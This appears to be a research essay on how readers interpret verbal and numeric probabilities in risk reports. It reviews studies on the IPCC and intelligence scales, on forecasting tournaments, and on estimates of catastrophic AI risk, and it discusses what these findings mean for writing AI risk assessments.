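The US scale starts at 1%, so strictly speaking it has no term for anything rarer. The IPCC scale is the most finely divided, with "exceptionally unlikely" for 0–1%, but even this term covers both one in a hundred and one in a million.

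Most of the estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey on biological weapons fall in this range. A British analyst would have to write "remote chance" for both the 0.3% risk of an epidemic and the 1.5% risk if AI passed the virology test. The same term would cover the risk with and without safeguards. An official who read only that term would not learn that the experts thought AI could multiply the risk by five, or that safeguards could remove about two-thirds of it.

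A reassuring phrase such as "almost certainly safe" still leaves room for a 5% chance of disaster. In 1964, Kent warned readers that the judgment that it was "almost certain Castro will not" shoot down an American spy plane still left an appreciable chance that he would.

The UK's national security risk assessment generally includes an event if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments estimate a percentage for accidents and natural hazards and convert it to a score from 1 to 5. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, they use the probability yardstick. A deliberate attack with the help of AI would count as a malicious risk, so any probability up to about 5% would fall under the yardstick's lowest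 term.

Agencies could add terms for smaller probabilities, such as one for 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and another for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend numbers for rare, severe outcomes where possible, because risk depends on the consequences as well as the probability. But analysts may not be able to tell such small probabilities apart. The middle half of the experts' first estimates of the epidemic risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so they would have disagreed about which of the new terms to use. Officials would at least see that disagreement, which they would miss if every expert used "remote chance".

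## How readers interpret probability words and numbers

An official vocabulary helps only if readers understand its words as intended. Psychologists test this by showing people a sentence containing a word such as "unlikely" and asking what percentage the author had in mind. Most participants have been members of the public, but a few studies recruited military officers or intelligence analysts. The sentences were mainly about climate and foreign affairs, not AI, and none contained a verdict such as "threshold not crossed". The results therefore apply most directly to words like "unlikely" and "low".

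### How widely readers disagree

Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. The largest open dataset he had found before that covered just over a hundred people.

"Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers. It means 40% to just under 50% on the UK yardstick, but readers of a British report who don't look this up probably form very different ideas of the risk.

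People also disagreed about which phrases convey higher probabilities, splitting almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen." Each person compared one pair of phrases twice, in reverse order the second time, and some contradicted their first answer.

In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski removed the most extreme answers for each phrase because some people may have misread it, for example by reading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". This makes sense in a study of what phrases mean, but a busy official can make the same mistake, so the dataset slightly understates how often readers get the wrong message.

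Anyone could take the quiz, so the participants may not resemble the public, let alone officials. But earlier research found similar disagreement. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people think an "unlikely" event has a 5% chance, while others think it has a 50% chance.

Suppose the assessors in the invented example write "unlikely" instead of 15%, and two officials have both decided to act on any probability above 10%. One takes the word to mean 5% and does nothing, while the other takes it to mean 50% and delays the release. They accept the same level of risk but act differently because neither received the assessors' estimate.

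### Whether a published key helps

A published key, such as the IPCC's table of words and ranges, should reduce this disagreement. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's key on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Everyone read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. One group saw only the words, another could open the table at any time, and the rest saw a numeric range beside each word.

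When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, although the IPCC defines it as less than 10%. Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. Including the range in the sentence helped more, lowering the median to 17%, but this was still above the stated limit of 10%.

The volunteers mostly erred towards 50%. A quarter of them took "very likely", which means more than 90%, to mean less than 70%. The wording may have added to the confusion, because half of the sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative. In one, it was very unlikely that heat waves would "not continue to become more frequent". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so double negatives probably don't explain most of the error.

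*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports the same pattern in a much larger study, with almost 11,000 responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. Readers in every sample interpreted the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numeric range appeared next to the word, and readers of different languages then agreed more closely with one another. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. For the most extreme words, adding the numbers doubled the share of readers whose answers matched the IPCC's definitions.

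The IPCC's overlapping ranges are confusing in themselves, which could be part of the problem. The US intelligence scale has ranges that don't overlap, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested it on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight statements from real US intelligence reports in one of four formats, then gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each statement was meant to convey.

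| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the number of percentage points that the reader's range and the official range share, divided by the total number they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

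The link helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people who had it ever clicked on it. Those who did looked up an average of two of the eight statements. Even among them, the overlap was only 44%, well below the 66% for ranges in brackets. So a reader who consults the key once and then reads on will often misjudge the words that follow. The NCSC's 2025 assessment directs readers to the yardstick in roughly this way.

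Another experiment measured what people remember of a probability scale they have just seen. Its 1,202 participants, from the United States and Canada, looked at NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used a word, a range, or both.

People whose forecast used only a word gave a median answer of about 50% for both "unlikely" and "likely". Many may have chosen 50% to mean "I don't know". About one in ten gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, as if they couldn't translate the word into a number. The forecast also said that "half" of the civilians would survive or die, which may have suggested 50% to people who had no other number. When the researchers excluded everyone who had answered 50%, the medians fell within NATO's ranges, but people who read only words still matched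 the scale less well than people who read numbers.

Organisations could instead define probability words to match how readers already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) derived numeric ranges this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For climate terms, they based the ranges on Americans' answers and tested them on British and Australian readers. About 40% of these readers' interpretations matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. For intelligence terms, they used answers from a small group of Canadian analysts and checked the results with British analysts. The analysts' use of the words didn't match the official scales either, so the difficulty isn't limited to the public.

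Budescu concludes that the IPCC's ranges for "very unlikely" and "very likely" are much too narrow and extreme for ordinary readers. Wider ranges would be easier to understand, but they would make the bottom of the scale even coarser, which is a serious drawback for catastrophic risks.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes, a property psychologists call directionality. For example, "there is a small chance of a flood" emphasizes that a flood could happen, while "a flood is unlikely" emphasizes that it probably won't.

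*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. The six experiments in the main article all used British residents. In one of these, 301 people answered questions about four probability phrases. They estimated the probability that each phrase conveyed and chose a reason to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…". They also judged whether a climate scientist who used the phrase in a televised discussion agreed with the other scientists. Finally, they used a graph of projected sea-level rise to choose an amount that each phrase would describe.

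| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | Chose a rise outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The four probabilities are close together, and if anything "unlikely" conveyed the highest. Yet "unlikely" led nearly everyone to think of reasons the flood would not happen, and most people applied it to a sea-level rise that no projection included. In a second experiment, 60% of the people who saw "unlikely" chose a rise that did not occur in any of the climate models, compared with 11% of those who saw "a small possibility". People who understood the graph perfectly made this choice as often as those who didn't.

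In a warning about a rare disaster, assessors might call the outcome "unlikely" because their analysis gives it a 15% chance, but readers may conclude that nothing in the analysis supports it.

Readers may also think that experts disagree about an event described as "unlikely". In an experiment with 802 people, Juanchich and colleagues attributed four statements about 3 °C of global warming to the IPCC and asked how many scientists out of 100 would agree. The average answer was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". The number did only slightly better than the positive phrase, so most of the gain over "unlikely" seems to come from directing attention to the chance that the event will happen, and little from the number looking scientific. Calling it "likely" that warming would not reach 3 °C didn't help, and the average answer was 40.

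The effect on worry was less consistent. The four statements about 3 °C caused about the same concern, but in another experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The phrase also had less effect on perceived agreement when the forecast was more extreme than participants had expected. That could limit its effect in AI risk assessments, because some officials may find any forecast of catastrophe more extreme than they expected.

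Directionality can change decisions too. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players of a computer game were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". Wintle and colleagues cite a medical example in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability.

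Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases for dangerous outcomes with a low probability. They would still use "unlikely" for a claim that readers can safely dismiss, such as the idea that current climate change is natural. They haven't tested whether the effects extend to policymakers or scientists.

### What "low risk of catastrophe" might convey

In August, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage to be "low". This wording resembles "the likelihood is low", which led 86% of readers to think of reasons why the flood wouldn't happen. But an official may instead read that there is "a low risk of catastrophe", which resembles "a low probability of severe drought", one of the positive phrases that Juanchich and colleagues recommend. The experiments didn't test "low risk", so it is unclear which way readers would take it.

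Anthropic's August rating covers severity as well as likelihood, so a reader who takes "low" to mean a 5% chance may be wrong about both the likelihood and what the rating measures.

The company's earlier wording, "very low but not negligible", is even harder to classify. "Very low" probably makes readers think less about a catastrophe, and "not negligible" probably makes them think about it more. If so, METR was right to quote the whole phrase when it agreed with the rating, because shortening it to "very low" would remove the warning.

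The severity of an outcome can also change how people read a probability word. *Lost in translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, discusses evidence that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is very bad. By that account, an official would read "unlikely" as a higher probability in "unlikely to cause a pandemic" than in "unlikely to cause a brief power cut".

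Readers could instead underestimate the probability of the worst outcomes. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) points out that in everyday language people choose a probability word partly by the size of the event. If speakers use stronger words for worse outcomes, listeners may learn to discount those words. They could then also discount them in a report that uses a fixed scale, where the words are not exaggerated. Budescu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why the public might underestimate the IPCC's probabilities.

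The two effects could partly cancel out, or one could outweigh the other in a particular setting. The events in these studies, such as extreme weather, were also far less severe than a global catastrophe. An author who writes "low risk of catastrophe" therefore can't predict whether the severity will lead readers to infer a higher or lower probability than the author meant.

Interpretations also vary by culture, which complicates international reports. In *Lost in translation?*, British interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person. If the two countries wrote a joint assessment using the same scale, their officials could still infer different probabilities from it.

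### Officials given words or numbers

A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided numeric probabilities because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, derived testable predictions from the objection that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If the objection is right, decision-makers who see numbers should be more willing to take risky action, or should react more strongly to both good and bad news. They should also be less willing to wait for more information.

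The researchers tested these predictions on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel, and on members of the public. Participants read fictional proposals and used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting. In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers hostage, and special forces had planned a rescue. Half the participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that a rescue there was "very likely" to succeed. The others read 65% and 80% instead.

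People supported action less when they saw probabilities as numbers instead of words. Among the 1,458 members of the public, average support was 0.45 points lower with numbers. In a group of 199 officials, support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Numbers also did not strengthen people's reactions to good and bad news.

The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes largely from a single scenario, though the public's responses point towards more caution in all three. The group of 199 officials read only one version of the hostage scenario. Another group of 208 also read about a drone strike and military aid, and across all three scenarios numbers made no significant difference to their support. On the version of the hostage scenario that both groups read, the second group's support fell by 0.92 points,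 about the same as the first group's.

Friedman and colleagues don't know why numbers had this effect, but numbers may let people combine the steps. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are at the compound and an 80% chance that the rescue succeeds if they are, the overall chance of success is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. "Likely" and "very likely" both sound encouraging, so a reader given only those words may not notice that the overall chance is only slightly better than even.

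Another possibility is that the two groups received different information. The researchers divided the probability scale into seven equal parts and converted each word to a number near the middle of its part, so "unlikely" became 35%. But an earlier review of many studies, which they cite, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Participants who read that civilian casualties were "unlikely" may therefore have assumed about half the risk that the other group was shown. Some of the caution may have come from the higher probability rather than from the numeric format.

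Either way, the study is evidence against the fear that giving officials a number will make them act recklessly, but it doesn't show that numbers would make AI policy safer. In the experiment, the cautious choice was to wait. When a developer is about to release a model, waiting lets the release go ahead, and an official who wants more information before intervening may get it too late.

Numbers were more of a problem for people who had to produce the estimates. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated probabilities for 35 questions about world affairs, some using percentages and others using seven standard words. Officials who used percentages chose values near 0% and 100% too often, and their errors were 14% larger than those of officials who used words, measured by the average squared difference between estimate and outcome. The worst performers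 accounted for much of the gap, which was not statistically significant among officials who did better than the median.

If an AI company replaced "low" with a percentage, inexperienced staff could give overconfident numbers, but training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), based on research with 1,894 national security officials who volunteered, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' probability judgements.

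Authors can add a confidence level to a probability, but *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define analytic confidence. An official may read "15%, low confidence" as a probability somewhat below 15%, when it means that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### Ranges and single figures

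A range can show uncertainty without a separate statement. In the Illinois experiment, some volunteers saw the IPCC's full ranges in the text and others saw narrower ones. The second group gave narrower ranges of their own. For "very unlikely", their ranges averaged 12 points wide, compared with 20 for the first group. Readers evidently notice how precise an author is, so assessors can use the width of a range to show how much they know.

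Ranges also remove one reason for avoiding numbers. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, review evidence that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. But many of the studies compared a vague word with an exact percentage. When researchers offered people two equally vague options, such as "possible" and "a likelihood of 30%–40%", most chose the numeric range. Assessors who say they dislike numbers may instead dislike false precision, which a range such as "5–30%" avoids.

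But readers can misunderstand a range too. Suppose American analysts estimate a 22% chance and write "unlikely (20–45%)". The range in brackets defines "unlikely", but a reader could easily take it for the analysts' own uncertainty and conclude that the chance might be as high as 45%. The analysts would be clearer if they wrote "22%" or the range they consider plausible.

Readers can interpret a range differently even when it does express the assessors' uncertainty. One may treat every value in "1–30%" as equally plausible, while another focuses on whichever end supports what she already believes. Psychologists have found that readers' political and social outlooks influence how they interpret ranges, and that giving a best estimate alongside the two limits reduces the differences. In the invented example, readers would be likely to differ less over "about 15%, and plausibly between 5% and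 30%" than over "5–30%" alone.

### Very small probabilities

There is the least evidence on how readers interpret probabilities below about 5%, the range where catastrophic risks usually fall. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what seven phrases from the US scale meant, without putting the phrases in a sentence. On average, respondents gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official 1–5%.

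If readers made similar errors with AI risks, they might interpret a phrase meant to convey 0.3% as 5% or more. They wouldn't necessarily take the risk more seriously, because a negative phrase such as "unlikely" could still turn their attention away from it. An official could overestimate the chance of an epidemic when asked for a number, yet ignore that risk when allocating money.

The methods of these studies make them a poor guide to smaller probabilities. The volunteers in Illinois answered by moving a cursor along a line 11.5 centimetres long, so one percentage point was about a millimetre, too small for anyone to distinguish 0.3% from 0.03%. In Kucharski's quiz, more than half of the answers were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in 5. People who think in steps of five or ten points have no obvious way to express a risk of one in a thousand.

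These studies therefore can't show whether an official would recognize that a 1.5% risk of an epidemic is five times a 0.3% risk, or would dismiss both as practically zero. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme ranges, such as 0–1%, but warn that readers may struggle to remember more than seven categories. A report that uses numbers can at least state the ratio, as in "five times as likely, though still only 1.5%".

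### Words and numbers together

Adding a numeric range to the word is the most reliable improvement found in these experiments. It worked for the IPCC's scale in 24 countries and for the American scale in the study by Wintle and colleagues. But all of these tests used members of the public. Officials read probability words more often and might need the numbers less, though analysts' own usage doesn't match their official scales, which suggests that experience isn't enough.

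When a forecast gives both a word and a number, readers seem to get most of the meaning from the number. In the experiment with NATO's scale, people who saw only a numeric range understood the forecast as well as people who saw the word and the range, on all three measures. Adding a word can even make a number harder to understand. In a study of warnings about a cancer treatment, people who read "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risk of side effects, and those who also read "common" overestimated it far more. People also still tend to associate "unlikely" with extreme outcomes when it appears with a figure such as 20%.

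One reason to keep the words alongside numbers is that some readers prefer them. Budescu and colleagues favour the combined format partly because it suits people with different preferences. This format may also be easier to introduce. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures such as "1/10" to its probability words between 2004 and 2011. Its members resisted at first because they thought the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they became used to them. The head of the trial reported that the numbers led people to pay more attention to the analysts' judgements.

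For an AI risk report, this evidence favours putting a percentage or range next to a probability word every time it appears, not only in a key at the front. Anthropic could write "low (about 0.5%)", for instance, or give the range of its staff's estimates if they couldn't agree on a figure. Even a wide range would rule out many of the meanings a reader might give to "low".

### When a language model summarises the report

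Officials who read an AI model's summary may not see the assessors' own words. *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes a study in *npj Complexity* that compared the percentages people and large language models attach to probability words. The percentages were mostly similar for extremes such as "impossible" but differed sharply for words such as "maybe". For example, a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance, while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

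Suppose assessors write that a model has an 80% chance of crossing a threshold within a year. A language model shortens this to "likely", and the official who reads the summary thinks of 65%. The official is no better off than if the assessors had used only a word. The reverse error can occur when an official asks a language model what "likely" means in an assessment and receives a percentage the assessors never had in mind.

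The models' estimates also changed with details that should have been irrelevant. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese often shifted the estimates, and switching from "he" to "she" often made them more rigid. Kejriwal and his colleagues found that more advanced reasoning didn't always correct the mismatch. Models released since the study may do better. An official can avoid much of the problem by telling the model to copy every probability exactly as the assessors wrote it.

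## What forecasting tournaments show about numeric probabilities

Writing "about 0.5%" beside "low" informs readers only if the assessors can tell a 0.5% risk from a 5% one. Forecasting tournaments offer the best evidence on whether people can do this. In a tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same future events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Most of the evidence comes from questions about world politics that resolved within a few months, so it applies much better to some judgements about AI than to others.

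### Scoring a forecast

A tournament question needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute later. One question from 2011 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters enter a probability and can change it until the question closes.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast whether the successor model in the invented example will cross the threshold within six months. Ann says 40%, Ben says 80%, and Carl says 50%, as he does for every question.

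| Outcome | Ann (40%) | Ben (80%) | Carl (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crosses | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| The model doesn't cross | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

If the model crosses, Ann's score is (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. Ben scores best in that case but worst if the model doesn't cross, because squaring the error gives confident mistakes a large penalty.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ann believes the chance is 40%, she expects a score of 0.24 for saying so (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16) and a worse score of 0.28 for saying 20% or 60%.

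Good calibration isn't enough for a good score. If 30% of events happen and a forecaster says 30% every time, she is perfectly calibrated, but she doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and her Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 90% for some events and 5% for the rest scores about 0.06 if the events happen at those rates. The second forecaster is better at what researchers call discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't.

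### The geopolitical tournaments of 2011 to 2015

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the largest tournaments. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions like those analysts face, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

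Its forecasters were volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2,246 who began the first year. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men and about three-quarters were American. They earned $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy. Few had the classified information available to professional analysts, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* notes that the project had no statistical models for most of the questions.

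The project assigned people at random to different conditions so it could measure what improved their forecasts. Some took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone and others in online teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes an improvement of roughly 10% each to training and teamwork, and another 35% to better ways of combining the forecasts. The project's best methods of combining forecasts put 86% of its daily forecasts on the right side of 50% and beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%.

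Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average the following year, as would be expected if they had only been lucky. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters scored about 0.125 in the first week, roughly what untrained people working alone scored in the last week (0.13). In effect, the superforecasters had gained weeks of warning. Some of that advantage may have come from their teammates rather than their own talent, since they differed from the other groups in both.

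The method of combining forecasts is harder to transfer to AI. The project pushed the group's average towards 0% or 100%, because forecasters who each hold a different piece of evidence know more together than any of them does alone. For example, squaring the odds turns an average of 70% (odds of 7 to 3) into 84% (odds of 49 to 9). But if the forecasters have all read the same papers, 70% may already be too confident. The project could use past outcomes to work out how far to push the average, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

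### What rounding costs

Tournament data can also show how much information a vocabulary such as Directive 203's discards. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 Good Judgment participants, rounded each to the midpoint of the range it fell in and rescored them. On the directive's scale, a 6% forecast falls in "very unlikely" (5–20%) and becomes 12.5%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.004 to 0.016. With only two categories, "probably yes" and "probably no", the same forecast becomes 25% and the error rises to 0.063.

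| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Loss with Directive 203's seven ranges | Loss with three equal ranges | Loss with two equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236% | 562% |

The losses are average percentage increases in the Brier score. Superforecasters' losses look very large partly because many of their scores were already close to zero, but their median loss with two ranges was still large, at 142%.

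Using the directive's seven ranges instead of percentages reduced accuracy by less than 1% for most forecasters. An agency that already uses the ranges well would gain little accuracy by switching to percentages, unless its analysts are exceptionally good. Using only two or three categories reduced accuracy much more. A developer that reports "crossed" when a crossing is more likely than not, and "not crossed" otherwise, uses a two-category scale.

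These figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost in practice when forecasts use words instead of numbers. Friedman and colleagues assumed that a reader would interpret each phrase as the middle of its official range, but the experiments on probability words found that many readers choose a probability outside that range. The forecasters also never had to choose the words themselves.

The results for low probabilities matter most for catastrophic risks, and they depend on who is forecasting. When Friedman and colleagues rounded every superforecaster estimate between 0% and 14% to the middle of that range, the median loss in accuracy was 32%. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding improved accuracy slightly at the median, which means many of their lowest estimates were overconfident. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially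 large for very rare events, which fits the superforecasters' results. But an ordinary assessor's estimate of 1% may not be much more informative than "under 14%".

People can apparently learn to be precise. Forecasters who had taken the training, worked in a team or answered more questions made finer distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories. Kent's "poets" might therefore have learned to use percentages with some practice.

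### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Volunteer forecasters may differ from professionals whose reports go to ministers. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts from real reports by a Canadian intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. The unit's analysts attached a number, from 0/10 to 10/10, to most of their forecasts, and experts later checked what had happened.

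The analysts were on the right side of 50% for 94% of the forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes corrected most of it by changing each 75% to 90% and each 25% to 10%, which reduced the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened from about 13 percentage points to 5. The underconfidence was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because analysts become cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences. If people assessing AI risk do the same, their most important probabilities may be too close to 50%.

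Vague wording made some of the forecasts hard to score. About a fifth of those with numbers described the event too loosely to tell whether it had happened, and roughly 16% of all forecasts had no number, only words such as "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes treated these cases as partial successes or 50% guesses, the Brier score worsened to between 0.09 and 0.10, which is still good.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) warn against concluding that intelligence analysts are generally this accurate. Nearly all the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half received an almost perfect score, which suggests that many questions were easy. Experts had done much worse in Tetlock's earlier research, where the forecasts often covered five years or more.

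They also point out that the Brier score penalises underprediction and overprediction equally, although failing to predict a big event is usually worse than a false alarm. A forecaster who gives 0% to a thousand separate events, and is wrong only about the outbreak of a world war, gets a nearly perfect score of 0.001, but a government that relied on her would have missed the warning it most needed. An AI assessor who called every model safe could also get an excellent score, even if one of those models turned out to be dangerous.

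### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to extend these methods to catastrophes and human extinction. It asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about such risks from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. They forecast alone, then in teams, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

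The organisers could not score forecasts on questions such as extinction by 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The theory was that careful people who look for the truth will arrive at similar answers. This theory is weaker when there is little evidence to find, because participants can then do well just by guessing what the group believes.

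The median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to its summary, the "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups seem to have started from different ideas about how the world works. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and was willing to rely on theoretical arguments with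 many steps. The skeptical group distrusted such arguments and thought sweeping changes usually happen slowly. If the question had been geopolitical, events would have settled some of this disagreement within a few months, but these participants had no outcomes to learn from.

### Checking the short-range forecasts

The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. The superforecasters' record in geopolitics might have suggested a stronger result.

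Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave it 24.6%. On a yes-or-no question that resolved "yes", those probabilities would earn Brier scores of 0.82 and 0.57, while Carl, who always says 50%, would score 0.25.

Most participants in the institute's 2025 biology survey also underestimated AI's progress on the virology test. These errors probably have a common cause. Someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about several benchmarks at once, so errors on a handful of such questions are limited evidence. Still, an official who sees a low probability that AI will soon acquire some measurable skill has reason to suspect that the estimate is too low.

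The check is weaker evidence about extinction. Faster progress could make a catastrophe more likely, and superforecasters who reached 0.38% by assuming slow progress should presumably raise their estimates. But the two groups disagreed most about how likely very capable AI is to cause human extinction, and no benchmark result tests that. The experts could have predicted benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters and still judged the danger less accurately.

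AI systems have since become strong forecasters. In 2024, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* tested 12 language models on 31 questions and found that their combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of a human crowd. By 2026, Alexander reported that AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

An AI system can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so it can build up a record much faster than a panel of experts. The questions have to concern the future, because its training data may include the answers to old ones. But a good record on elections and inflation doesn't show that an AI system or a person can forecast AI catastrophes. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the AI models give a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and the human experts give 2%. Nobody can yet check which figure is closer to the truth.

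### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore numeric estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction from AI.

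One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, called a reference class, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster could instead rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often catastrophic asteroid impacts should occur without having seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as size increases. Forecasters have no comparable model of technological progress and government.

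Without either, the forecaster has to rely on their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in geopolitics. For extinction, they object that success at ordinary questions may not carry over, and that errors about very rare events barely affect scores. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million risk a probability of 1%. Using Brier scores, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

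That number is so large partly because the calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If both answer the same questions, a similar calculation gives roughly 80,000. This is still far more questions than any tournament has included, so the objection still holds.

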